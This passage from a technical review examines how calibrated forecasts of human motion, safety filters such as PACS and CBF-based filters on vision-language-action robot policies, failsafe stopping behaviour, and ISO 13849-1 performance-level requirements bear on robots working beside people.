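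The calibration holds only if new inputs resemble the held-out recordings, so the system has two detectors meant to flag inputs that don't. One scores the camera image and the other scores the last 50 poses. Both measure how strongly a network's output depends on weights that the training data barely constrained. Each detector's threshold is set to reject roughly a tenth of familiar inputs.

A forecast needs 50 poses in a row. If the system discarded every rejected image, and 5 percent of images failed the test independently of one another, only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, of forecasts would have a complete input. Instead, the system fills each gap with the pose it had forecast for that moment. It accepts a new forecast once the last three poses all come from accepted images and the movement passes a separate test. Until then it keeps using the old forecast, which runs out after 0.4 seconds.

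In practice, rejected images come in clusters, which disrupt forecasting less than scattered rejections would. When all 50 poses had to come from accepted images, the input was incomplete 16.6 percent of the time. The three-pose rule reduced this to 12.6 percent and raised the average error by only 1.9 percent. Even so, the system had no fresh forecast about a quarter of the time.

Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration doesn't cover forecasts reused as input. They argue that a forecast pose is more likely to resemble the calibration data than an image the detector has just rejected. This is convincing when a reflection on the lens briefly interrupts detection and the worker keeps moving as before. But if the worker changes direction during the reflection, the system misses the change. It fills the gap with forecast poses and bases the next forecast on them. In principle,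 more than half of the 50 input poses could be earlier forecasts.

A more cautious design would let the region grow at top speed from the last accepted image. The robot would slow down more often, but the system would not treat its own predictions as measurements.

The detectors passed only easy tests. The image detector gives a tiger picture a higher score than an ordinary image 99.8 percent of the time. The motion detector gives a movement with shuffled frames a higher score than an ordinary movement 98.6 percent of the time. A worker tripping or catching a falling bracket is a much subtler case. In the main test, the detectors removed 2 of the 436 failed forecasts. Nearly all the failures began with input that looked normal, so better detection of unfamiliar input would have prevented very few of them.

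### Coverage in other tests

*CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition for success. A forecast counts as correct only if the whole body stays inside its region at every future moment. A simple way to stay within a permitted miss rate is to divide it equally among the moments. With a permitted rate of 10 percent and 25 moments, each moment is allowed 0.4 percent, and the regions become very large. On Human3.6M, this approach covered 98 percent of movements, well above the required 90 percent.

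CRISP reduces the size of the regions in two ways. It shapes each region with a covariance matrix that combines measured errors with the structure of the skeleton, since errors at neighbouring joints tend to be similar. It also uses a copula, a function that describes how often large errors at different moments occur together. A hand that has left its region at 0.6 seconds is probably still outside at 0.64, so counting these as two separate risks makes the regions larger than necessary. The resulting regions covered 90.3 percent of movements on Human3.6M and between 89.8 and 90.0 percent on three other datasets. On Human3.6M, they were less than a third as large as those from equal division, by the team's measure of volume.

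These results are closer to their target than those of Thumm and colleagues, but on Human3.6M the calibration and test movements came from the same person. The two studies suggest that conformal prediction works well for behaviour like that in the calibration data and less well for a new person.

Wei and colleagues also tested collision warnings on the CHICO recordings of operators beside a KUKA robot arm. A program using only the forecast warned if it predicted that any limb would come within 20 centimetres of the robot arm. When CRISP was added, the program also warned if at least a fifth of the region around either wrist overlapped the danger zone.

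| Method | Collisions with a warning | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SeS-GCN forecast alone | 47% | 82% |
| SeS-GCN with CRISP | 68% | 65% |

The regions helped but also caused more false warnings. The program still missed 32 percent of collisions, even though the regions covered almost 90 percent of movements in normal work. Part of the difference comes from the warning rule, which ignores small overlaps. The rest is probably because the team measured coverage on sequences without collisions, as earlier work on CHICO had done, and people who are about to hit the arm may move differently.

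Coverage can also fall far short of its target. *Uncertainty-aware calibrated 3D human motion forecasting* (Ma, Li and Liang, 2026) uses an invertible network to map movements into a latent space and calibrates the predicted distribution there. According to Thumm and colleagues, the method reached a coverage of 0.793 when the target was 0.95, so it missed about four times as often as intended. The shortfall may come from differences between the calibration and test movements, or from the way coverage was counted, since an exactly invertible mapping would not change coverage by itself.

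SPARC avoids that problem in its tests only because Hossain and colleagues shuffle the evaluation recordings before calibrating on 512 short stretches and testing on 1,024 others. This makes the two groups exchangeable, so the test can't show how well the method works with a new person or in a new workplace. The 95 percent target also applies to each coordinate separately. A wrist has three coordinates, so it could lie outside its box in up to 15 percent of cases even if each coordinate meets the target.

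The team says that its calibration under changed conditions is an empirical result, not a guarantee. One variant sets separate thresholds for familiar and unfamiliar movements. This keeps easy, familiar movements from hiding misses in unfamiliar ones, but the calibration data must include enough unfamiliar movements, which studios rarely record.

In 2016, Pereira and Althoff tested a worst-case model on a wider range of movements. They built the model from movements that test subjects performed, then compared it with a public motion-capture database. The model's regions contained every movement in the database that involved everyday activities, sport or dance. This is stronger evidence than a test on a single actor, although a database can't contain every possible movement.

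### When people react to the robot

Even a forecaster calibrated on the right workers can lose its coverage once a robot starts to use it. Small prediction regions let the robot speed up, and people may move differently beside a faster arm than they did beside the slow one in the recordings. Recalibrating the forecaster changes the robot's speed again, and people may react to that as well.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call this an endogenous distribution shift because the system itself causes it. Collecting more data beside the slow arm wouldn't help, since the new behaviour doesn't occur there.

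Cao and Bansal's filter uses adaptive conformal prediction to resize its regions after each hit or miss, which requires no model of how people react. But the method limits only the long-run average miss rate, so many misses could still occur in the first minutes after conditions change. It also relies on misses to correct itself, and misses are rare at the rates needed for safety. With a target of one miss in 10,000 and 25 forecasts a second, a miss should occur about every 400 seconds. If the true rate doubled, the system would need many minutes, and probably hours, to distinguish the change from chance, and it would keep shrinking the regions between misses during that time.

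Another approach is to predict the reaction before the robot moves. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot crossing a crowd. The robot makes a plan, simulates how pedestrians would respond to it, and measures the error of its forecasts in those simulations. It then draws new regions, makes a new plan, and repeats this a few times.

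The team compared three ways to calibrate the forecasts in 100 simulated crossings with ten pedestrians. Offline calibration used the movement of pedestrians with no robot among them, and the adaptive method used the latest 7.5 seconds of movement. In theory, at least 75 percent of the forecasts would hold for the full 1.25 seconds they covered.

| Calibration | Coverage | Successful crossings | Time to cross |
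|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, without the robot | 85% | 99 of 100 | 11.4 s |
| Adaptive | 91% | 98 of 100 | 11.7 s |
| Interaction-aware | 93% | 98 of 100 | 11.1 s |

Offline calibration, which ignores the pedestrians' reactions, had coverage eight percentage points lower than the interaction-aware method. Its coverage was still well above the guaranteed 75 percent, and it led to no more failed crossings than the other methods. The adaptive method did worse with only five pedestrians because it had too little recent data, and its coverage fell below 75 percent in a notable number of crossings.

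The simulation probably overstates how well the interaction-aware method performs, because the same program controlled the pedestrians in the method's internal simulations and in the test. Huang and colleagues expect real people to be harder to simulate. Their guarantee also weakens quickly in a crowd. If each prediction may miss with probability α, the guaranteed minimum probability of avoiding everyone is 1 − αNT for N people and T time steps. With their values of α = 0.05, N = 10 and T = 5, this is negative, so there is no effective guarantee. Guaranteeing 99 percent with the same N and T would require an α of 0.0002.

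Binny and Dixit recalibrate with real interactions instead of an internal simulation. Their system records how others behave around the current controller, recalculates the regions, updates the controller and repeats. The process settles if each round produces a smaller change than the last. For example, if widening the regions by 8 centimetres affects people's behaviour enough to change the next calibration by at most 4 centimetres, the change after that is at most 2. If people react more strongly, the system may swing back and forth. A fast arm makes people hesitate, which widens the regions and slows the arm, and then people relax and the regions shrink again. In simulations with two or three moving agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods.

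The guarantee applies only once the process has settled, so it doesn't protect people in the early rounds. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, try to keep a guarantee in every round. Their robot starts with a region large enough for any permitted behaviour. After each round, it measures the errors to set a new region, then enlarges that region by the furthest people's movements could shift in response to the next change of plan. If the measured radius is 20 centimetres and the planned increase in speed can shift a worker's hand by at most 5 centimetres, the next radius is 25 centimetres.

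This is the soundest of the replies, because the robot increases its speed only when data from the previous increase support it. But it requires a known limit on how strongly people react to a change in the robot's motion. Such a limit may exist for a pedestrian who sees a car slow down. It is harder to justify for a worker, who may ignore ten small increases in speed, then startle and jerk away at the eleventh.

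The amount of data is another obstacle. To allow for unlucky recordings, the method replaces the permitted miss rate α with the stricter value

α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

where n is the number of recorded runs and δ is the accepted chance that the recordings are misleading. The result has to be positive. With δ at 1 percent, a permitted miss rate of 5 percent takes more than 900 runs in every round. A permitted rate of 0.01 percent, the one that Thumm and colleagues use, would take about 230 million.

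*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the first two kinds of reply similarly. Online adaptation controls only the long-run average of misses, and repeated recalibration has been proven to converge but not to maintain coverage after each update. Like the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the paper's proposed method relies on a limit to how much the errors can change.

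All of these studies concern vehicles, drones or simulated crowds. None includes people working with their hands next to a robot arm, where distances are shorter and reactions faster.

### Measurements that would settle the question

On present evidence, a forecast can't by itself support a PL d safety function at a busy bench. Nobody has tested forecasts on enough people to show whether they are reliable enough for this. Thumm and colleagues name a larger and more diverse set of movements as a next step.

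Factories could collect such data without extra risk by running a forecaster in the background while a standard separation monitor controls the robot. The software would record every joint that leaves its predicted region, how far outside it goes and what the worker was doing. The data would have to keep fast movements, dropped parts, stumbles and people who walk in from the side. The results should also appear separately for each kind of movement.

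When testing a forecaster, the number of people matters more than the number of forecasts. If the forecaster makes no serious misses for 299 randomly chosen workers, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it would make one for fewer than one worker in a hundred over a similar period. A million forecasts for one worker can't support that conclusion. Calibration should also use many people, and they should be different people from those in the test.

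Demonstrating PL d directly would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, again at 95 percent confidence. No laboratory could log that many hours, but 1,000 robots working two shifts, the size of fleet that GXO is aiming for, would do so in nine months. The robots would also have to move at the speeds that the forecasts are meant to permit, so engineers would need to raise the speed in small steps and measure again after each.

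The most informative result would be how far hands move outside their predicted regions during sudden movements. If the distance is only a few centimetres, even when workers grab at falling parts, a small extra margin would cover it, and the robot would keep most of the 27 centimetres it gained. If the distance is 30 centimetres or more, the margin would have to be about as large as the gain, and the worst-case model would work just as well without a forecast.

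## What happens to a learned policy when a safety filter intervenes

A robot will sometimes start a movement that enters the region around a worker, whether engineers set that region from a forecast of the worker's motion or from a top speed. The safety filter then has to change the movement, and the policy has to continue from wherever that change leaves the arm. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proves that its filter enforces the same constraints however badly the learned parts perform. The proof doesn't cover hazards that the filter's model leaves out, or guarantee that the robot finishes its task.

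### Changing the path or only the speed

A CBF filter usually changes the direction of a movement. At every control step, it picks the velocity u that is closest to the policy's velocity u_π and still respects the barrier:

minimize ‖u − u_π‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here h is the gap to the obstacle. With γ at 10 per second and a gap of 1 centimetre, the gap may shrink by at most 10 centimetres per second. Suppose the policy moves the gripper at 30 centimetres per second, at 45 degrees to the line towards a bottle, so that its speed is 21 centimetres per second towards the bottle and 21 sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the bottle to 10 centimetres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the gripper now travels at 65 degrees to the line and slides past the bottle.

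Path-consistent braking multiplies the whole velocity by one number between 0 and 1, so the gripper slows or stops without leaving its 45-degree line. If a worker's hand is in the way, the gripper continues along the line once the hand has gone, but it never gets past a bottle that nobody moves.

### What a detour does to the policy

A policy trained by imitation has learned what to do in the situations its demonstrators recorded. If they always carried brackets 10 centimetres above the bench, the recordings contain no view from 30 centimetres up, and nothing in the training determines what the policy does there. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with AEGIS, a CBF filter for VLA policies. After the filter steered the arm around an obstacle, the arm was sometimes higher than in almost all of the training data, and the policy could then behave erratically and fail to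 return to its goal.

Action chunks add a simpler error because the policy can't account for corrections that the filter makes partway through a chunk. If the chunk consists of small relative movements and the filter lifts the gripper by 5 centimetres halfway through, the gripper ends up 5 centimetres above the bracket. The next chunk can correct this if the new images resemble something in the recordings.

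A detour also requires planning ahead, but the filter in the bottle example chooses the best velocity only for the present moment. It may push the gripper to one side of an obstacle while the policy keeps pulling it back to the other.

### Braking along the policy's own path

Römer and colleagues designed PACS, short for path-consistent safety filtering, to avoid such detours. It turns each action chunk into a movement that the robot can stop at any point:

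1. The policy outputs a chunk of small changes in joint angles. PACS adds them up, starting from the arm's current position, to get a series of waypoints. In the trials on a real arm, the robot used the first six changes of each chunk, which cover about 0.2 seconds.
2. A planner computes the fastest smooth motion through all the waypoints, within limits on the joints' speed, acceleration and jerk. This takes about 5 milliseconds.
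3. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter puts the next short piece of this motion through SARA shield's check. If the piece fails, the robot brakes along the same path, and resumes when a later check succeeds.

Earlier filters of this type accepted only a single goal at which the arm comes to rest. Given a chunk of many small actions, they would make the robot stop at every waypoint or skip some. In simulation, a version that planned each action separately completed 41 percent of tasks, while PACS completed 69 percent by planning through the whole chunk.

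Braking could also put a policy in an unfamiliar situation if its inputs included speed. Römer and colleagues therefore gave their real-world policies only camera images and joint angles, so a paused arm produces much the same inputs as one moving through the same position. Leaving out speed doesn't help with tasks that depend on it. The arm that threw tomatoes from a dustpan in Cao and Bansal's tests would throw them short if a filter slowed it down, and a part on a conveyor belt keeps moving while the arm waits.

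### Sorting, handing over and feeding

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a Franka FR3 arm in three tasks, with 30 runs for each combination of policy and filter. In the sorting task, the robot put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. No contact with a moving robot was acceptable in this task. In the handover task, the robot took a block from a moving hand. The energy limit was 0.014 joules if the robot could clamp the hand and 0.265 joules if the hand was free. For an effective mass of 3 kilograms, those limits correspond to about 10 and 42 centimetres per second.

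In the feeding task, the robot put a fork with food into a mouth. The limit was 0.001 joules because the fork might touch an eye. At that limit, the same 3 kilograms can move at only 2.6 centimetres per second. The team used a printed face with a cut-out mouth for the measured runs and then tried the task with a real person.

Most of the policies used diffusion, which generates movements by refining noise. SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, was used only in the handover task because it had difficulty achieving the precision that the other tasks required.

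| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time steps outside the limits, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |
| Average | 79% | 80% | 56% |

Every run broke the limits at some point without a filter, and none did with PACS. Breaking a limit means that the robot could have hit the person with more energy than the limit allowed, even if it never touched them. Römer and colleagues conclude that a policy can't learn to behave safely around moving objects from demonstrations alone. Tests of policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task can't establish this for all imitation learning, but they do show that such a policy can do its task well and still be far from meeting the limits.

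The team also ran the sorting task with a CBF filter, which succeeded in 43 percent of runs (roughly 13), compared with 80 percent (roughly 24) for PACS. In the recorded paths, PACS slowed the gripper near the person but kept it within the area that the demonstrations covered. The CBF filter did worse because it often pushed the gripper out of that area, and the policy then took several seconds to recover or never did.

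In simulation, with a ball moving across the table, the CBF filter completed 4 percent of tasks, while PACS completed 69 percent when no contact was allowed and 72 percent with energy limits. Braking barely affected completion, since the same system with its safety checks turned off completed 70 percent. But a conventional controller without this system completed 91 percent. Römer and colleagues attribute most of the loss to small errors in converting gripper movements into joint movements. The real arm, whose policies commanded its joints directly, did not have this loss.

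### Filters that steer VLA policies around obstacles

Several other groups have put CBF filters on VLA policies and found that the robot often completes more tasks with them. Hu and colleagues' AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and software fits an ellipsoid around it using depth data. The filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, away from the first.

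To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks, either beside the target or across the robot's path. AEGIS raised the average success rate of the policy π0.5 from 58 to 68 percent. But on the longest tasks the rate fell from 54 to 46 percent, which fits the idea that each detour gives the policy another chance to fail.

AEGIS fixes the obstacle's position at the start of a run, whereas KNOWS, the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), updates it at every step. KNOWS reads one of the policy's attention heads, a part of the network that weighs different areas of the image. The head shows which object the policy is approaching, and the filter treats everything else as an obstacle. This takes less than a millisecond, but it makes the filter depend on the policy it is supposed to check. If the policy mistakes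 a worker's glove for the object it should pick up, the filter may stop protecting the hand as the gripper reaches for it.

The forearm can also knock things over while the gripper stays clear. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a filter that protects the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and follows the hazard by tracking points in the camera image. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covers the whole arm. The software maps the occupied space, then solves Poisson's equation in the free space to get a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space. The filter keeps this function from going negative at hundreds of points on the arm and on any object it holds.

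All four groups tested π0.5. In the table, the figures for KNOWS are averages over four sets of tasks with moving obstacles.

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions, without and with filter | Success, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Still | 83% → 31% | 58% → 68% |
| KNOWS | Moving | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter | Moving or still | 65.6% → 27.3% | 63% → 61% |
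| VLPSA | Still | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49% → 56% |

The groups scored the runs differently, so the changes within each row are more meaningful than the differences between rows. Agarwal and Raghunathan count a collision when the hazard moves by more than a millimetre. The share of runs in which the simulator recorded contact with the robot fell from 54 to 13 percent.

Fuller protection left more tasks unfinished. With stationary obstacles, Agarwal and Raghunathan's multi-link filter raised the share of runs that were safe but unfinished from 1.5 to 22 percent. VLPSA avoided collisions in 91.2 percent of runs, up from 23.1 percent, but success fell from 50 to 39 percent in tasks with varied target objects. The policy sometimes kept reaching for something that the filter would not let it touch. When Wilkinson and colleagues reran AEGIS under their own rules, it collided three times as often as VLPSA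 but finished about the same share of runs safely, 54 percent compared with 52 percent.

A filter can also act while the policy is still producing its movements. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the constraints inside the process that turns noise into an action chunk. In SafeLIBERO's tasks with varied objects, this method avoided collisions in 84 percent of runs and succeeded in 86 percent, compared with 75 and 80 percent for AEGIS. The robot was also slower, taking about 50 percent more steps.

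### Why the two sets of results disagree

The results differ partly because collisions have different effects on the tasks. In SafeLIBERO, an unfiltered robot often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides or blocks the target. A filter that prevents this removes a common cause of failure, and that benefit can outweigh the harm from detours. In the sorting task, passing dangerously close to a hand didn't disturb the blocks, so the filter had no such failures to prevent.

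The obstacles also differ in whether they move out of the way. A person who reaches for a green block soon takes their hand away, so an arm that waits loses a few seconds. A milk carton in the robot's path stays there, so a robot that could only brake would sit in front of it until time ran out. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that PACS is for moving obstacles and leave replanning around stationary ones to future work.

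Römer and colleagues tested only one CBF filter, and its 4 percent in simulation is far below what other groups report for theirs, so 43 percent is not a fair estimate of what every CBF filter would achieve on the sorting task. The comparison shows that steering can ruin a competent policy, but not that it always will.

### Training a policy to tolerate detours

If detours cause trouble because the recordings don't cover them, developers can record more varied movements. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with InteR-VLA on two tasks: putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every run, and a CBF filter like AEGIS kept the gripper away from it.

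The team trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, another VLA policy, on equal numbers of demonstrations. In one set, the arm took the usual direct path. In another, it took curved or offset paths with nothing in the way. In a third, it went over or around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs that finished without a collision.

| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
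|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoiding obstacles, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

When π0.5 was trained on direct demonstrations, the filter prevented every collision but left the policy almost unable to complete the tasks. Without the filter, the same policy had completed 30 to 45 percent of them by pushing through the obstacle. Training on varied demonstrations restored most of its ability, even though they contained no blocked paths.

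The argument behind this is short. Let p₀ describe how often a robot is in each state in ordinary demonstrations, p_ν the same for the varied ones, and p_S the same for a robot running with the filter. If a share β of the training data is varied, the distance D between the training data and filtered operation satisfies

D(training, p_S) ≤ (1 − β)·D(p₀, p_S) + β·D(p_ν, p_S)

D adds up the differences in probability over all states, so it lies between 0 and 2. Three quarters of the data in these tests were varied, so if the ordinary demonstrations were at a distance of 1.8 from p_S and the varied ones at 1.0, the mixture would be at 1.2 or less. The evidence for the method is the table rather than this calculation, because p_S is unknown until the robot runs and a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that the policy will finish its task.

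The policies still needed the filter after training. Without it, π0.5 trained on varied paths avoided the obstacle in 80 percent of sponge runs, and in 50 percent when the obstacle was unfamiliar. The policy trained on avoidance succeeded less often, in 65 and 35 percent of runs respectively.

Reinforcement learning can also prepare a policy for the filter. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) keeps the filter in place during training, so the policy learns from what the filter does to each action. In a test environment very different from the training one, the policy succeeded in 61.4 percent of runs. Success fell to 6.2 percent when the training calculation assumed that every change in the action passed through the filter unaltered. A policy seems to need training that accurately models the filter's effect, as well as experience of being corrected.

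Römer worked on both PACS and InteR-VLA. InteR-VLA states the main objection to braking, which is that a robot can't finish a task by braking if it has to leave its path. That is a good reason to train policies for detours, but the test was narrow. It involved a sponge and a drawer, and the obstacles did not move.

### Slow obstacles and fast hands

Moving obstacles in these benchmarks are much slower than people. Agarwal and Raghunathan's obstacles move at 0.05 metres per second, while the speed assumed for a person in separation monitoring is 1.6 metres per second, 32 times as fast. Park and colleagues deliberately made their obstacles slower than the arm, and these travel between two points in 1.5 seconds and then stop.

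Speed matters first because the filter's information goes out of date. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter measures the hazard's position every quarter of a second. In that time, the hazard moves 1.25 centimetres at 0.05 metres per second, but a person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 40 centimetres. When they moved an obstacle 5 centimetres from the position the filter had recorded, the filter lost almost three quarters of its benefit. A person at the same 1.6 metres per second covers that distance in 31 milliseconds, less than one step of the control loop.

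Steering also requires the arm to move sooner and faster when the hazard is faster. With γ set to 10, a CBF filter that accounts for the hazard's motion lets the arm stand still until an object approaching at 0.05 metres per second is half a centimetre away. If a hand approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the arm must start to retreat when the gap is 16 centimetres, and at 5 centimetres it must be retreating at 1.1 metres per second. An arm moving towards the hand can't reverse that quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a fast obstacle can require more speed than the robot has.

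Separation monitoring avoids this demand by treating a stationary robot as safe, and PACS makes the same assumption. The PACS sorting trials included different human movements and speeds, but Römer and colleagues don't report how fast the hands moved. In one continuous trial of VLPSA on a real arm, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way while the robot twice put a banana into a bowl. The safety function stayed positive throughout.

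*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compares two safety filters on the same learned policy beside a fixed obstacle. The filter based on distance acted about 0.1 seconds before the closest approach and braked hard. The filter that calculated where the policy was heading began correcting it 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before that point, and the motion was smoother. But a person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.4 metres in 0.9 seconds, so correcting the policy that early around people would require forecasts of human motion, whose reliability is still in doubt.

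### When the filter finds no safe action

A CBF filter may have no available velocity that satisfies all its constraints, for example when two obstacles close in from opposite sides. The robot's response in that situation matters more for safety than how smoothly it avoids an object such as a carton.

| Filter | What the robot does if no action passes |
|---|---|
| PACS | Brakes along the last checked failsafe trajectory |
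| KNOWS | Makes an emergency stop |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter | Carries out the policy's original action |
| AEGIS | No fallback described |
| VLPSA | No fallback described |

Agarwal and Raghunathan's choice leaves the robot without a filter when the danger is greatest. They acknowledge this and treat the lower collision rate as a measured result, not a guarantee. This may be tolerable in a simulation with a milk carton, but no filter that protects people should work this way. KNOWS does better, but it starts searching for a way to stop only after it has failed to find a safe action, when the arm may be moving too fast to stop in time. PACS prepares a stop before each movement begins.

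A safety filter that stops the robot can leave it stuck. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *X-Safe* with an arm that moved a can between cluttered bins. Their filter samples about a thousand nearby arm positions, finds a region almost free of collisions, and shortens any action that would leave it. If the search fails, the arm moves towards the middle of the region. The robot succeeded in 66 percent of runs with this retreat, but in only 44 percent when it stopped instead. After a stop, the policy kept proposing the movement that the filter had just blocked, so the arm stayed where it was.

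A fallback that retreats can also conflict with the policy. On a second arm, the policy moved the arm towards an obstacle and the fallback moved it away, and in some runs this repeated until the run failed. The filter prevented every collision, but the success rate fell from 52 to 44 percent, and successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. *CarryOn* (2026) also uses a short retreat when the first action of a chunk is unsafe. If only later actions are unsafe, the robot carries out the safe beginning of the chunk. Its distance checks include the carried object.

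Beaudin and colleagues consider obstacles that stay still for long periods, and they say that handling people would require further work. Backing away from a shelf is usually harmless, but a robot that backs away from one worker may hit another. A retreat near people therefore needs the same check as any other movement, and the robot needs to be ready to stop if the retreat fails that check.

### When stopping does harm

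A humanoid can't simply freeze in mid-stride, because its balance depends on its forward speed while one foot is in the air. Braking along the planned path could tip it over. If a 70-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 550 joules, while SARA shield allows 0.49 joules for a blunt blow to a hand. A failsafe trajectory for a walking robot therefore has to end in a stable stance, which may take another step, possibly towards the person. The arms can stop sooner if that doesn't upset the robot's balance. The tests of PACS and of the CBF filters used arms on fixed bases, so they provide no evidence about stopping a walking robot.

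An arm that has trapped a hand against the bench can do harm by staying still. The energy limit keeps the initial force small. At the stiffness the standard gives for a hand, an impact of 0.014 joules on a clamped hand compresses the tissue by about 0.6 millimetres and produces a force of 46 newtons. But an arm with locked brakes may keep pressing that hard until someone releases it, and the force can grow if the motors keep pushing. The robot should limit its motor force and back away a few centimetres along the path it has just travelled. The filter has to check that path again because the worker's other hand may have moved behind the gripper since the arm passed.

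How a robot should stop also depends on what it is holding. When an arm slows at 2.5 metres per second squared, as in Parma and colleagues' experiments, the surface of the liquid in a mug tilts by about 14 degrees. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the liquid rises by about a centimetre at one side, and sloshing can take it higher. If the mug holds hot tea, a gentler stop may prevent a burn, but halving the deceleration doubles the braking distance, so the filter has to start slowing the arm earlier. It can do that only if it has information about the tea. In the feeding task, a stop can leave a fork in someone's mouth, and a slow withdrawal would probably be safer than making the person pull away.

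None of this rules out a filter like PACS. Its proof requires only that each failsafe motion end in a state that remains safe, and a plain stop is the simplest example. Engineers could instead have a walking robot step into a stable stance, or have a robot carrying a full mug stop gently with the mug upright. They would still have to work out and check the failsafe motion before the robot begins the movement that it would interrupt.

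### A trial that would settle the dispute

A fair comparison would use one VLA policy, one arm, and one system for tracking people, and change only the intervention. One version would brake, another would steer, and a third would brake first and steer only if the path was still blocked after two seconds. The comparison would test each version with both ordinary and varied demonstrations. The obstruction would leave within a few seconds in half the runs and stay in the other half.

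A padded dummy arm on a motorized rail could cross the robot's path at speeds from 0.05 to 2 metres per second without putting anyone at risk. The team would record the share of tasks finished safely, the time they took, the energy of any contact, and what the robot did when it found no safe action. Some runs should begin with a full mug in the gripper or with the dummy's hand flat on the bench.

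The direct comparisons on real arms so far used 20 to 30 runs per condition. A team would need about 140 runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80 and 65 percent. Testing the twelve combinations would take 1,680 runs at each speed, or about 14 hours of robot time at 30 seconds a run, which a laboratory could easily manage.

The evidence so far suggests that braking works better when the obstruction soon leaves and steering works better when it stays. If so, the version that brakes first would do best, and the most useful thing to measure would be how long it should wait before going round. If steering with varied demonstrations instead matched braking at 1.6 metres per second, with no contact above the limits, there would be little reason to accept robots that wait behind a mug left in their way.

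## Which of these methods can be certified

Before people may work beside the robot at the packing bench, someone, usually the integrator, has to show that the functions protecting them are reliable enough. The integrator is the firm that combines the arm, gripper, sensors and software into a working cell. It assesses the risks, sets a performance level for each safety function and documents that the finished cell reaches it. For some products, an independent body also has to check the evidence. A filter that succeeds in every trial can still miss the required level, because the standards also cover how engineers designed it and what happens when part of it breaks.

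### What PL d requires besides a low failure rate

ISO 13849-1 bases the required performance level (PL) on risk, using a chart with three questions: whether the injury could be serious and permanent, whether people are exposed often, and whether they could usually avoid the harm. If an arm could crush the hand of someone who works beside it all day, the chart gives PL d if the worker has a fair chance of pulling away and PL e if not. If the worst possible injury is a bruise, the chart gives PL c at most.

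PL d requires more than a PFH_D below one in a million. Most designs at this level also have two channels, for example two processors that can each read the scanner and stop the motors, so that no single fault disables the stop. The system must also detect its own faults. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that it detects, weighted by how often they occur. Coverage below 60 percent counts as none, and 90 to 99 percent counts as medium.

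Two channels help little if one event can disable both. Suppose each channel has a dangerous failure rate λ of one in 100,000 hours, a self-test every T = 8 hours reveals any fault, and a share β of faults affects both channels at once. The rate at which both fail is roughly

λ²T + βλ

With no shared faults, this is 8 failures in 10 billion hours. A β of 2 percent raises it to about one in 5 million hours, about 250 times as often, and a β of 10 percent raises it to the PL d limit. ISO 13849-1 therefore has designers score their protection against common causes. They need at least 65 points out of 100. Using different technologies in the two channels earns 20, and physically separating the channels earns 15.

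Software doesn't wear out, so its faults come from mistakes in the specification or the code. The standard addresses these through the development process, in which engineers write down what the software must do, design it in modules, test each module and the whole against the specification, and assess the effect of every later change.

A learned network can't easily meet most of these requirements. Two computers running the same network protect against a broken processor, but if the network doesn't recognize a worker in a dark coat, both computers miss that worker. For errors of this kind, β is 100 percent. Self-diagnosis is also harder. A controller can compare a relay's position with the one it commanded, but a network's output for an empty bench looks the same as its output for a bench where it has missed someone. And engineers can't trace a requirement such as "detect a hand under a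 cardboard flap" to particular weights, as they can to lines of code.

### What each approach could have certified today

| Approach | Parts that engineers can certify | Parts that remain uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case separation | Scanners, speed monitoring, the stop | Body tracking with ordinary cameras |
| Contact limits | Limits on speed and force | Recognition of the object in the gripper |
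| Forecasts of motion | A speed limit that ignores the forecast | The forecaster |
| Safety training | Nothing in the policy itself | The policy and any reasoning model above it |
| Uncertainty as a hazard | The stop that an alarm triggers | The world model and the alarm |

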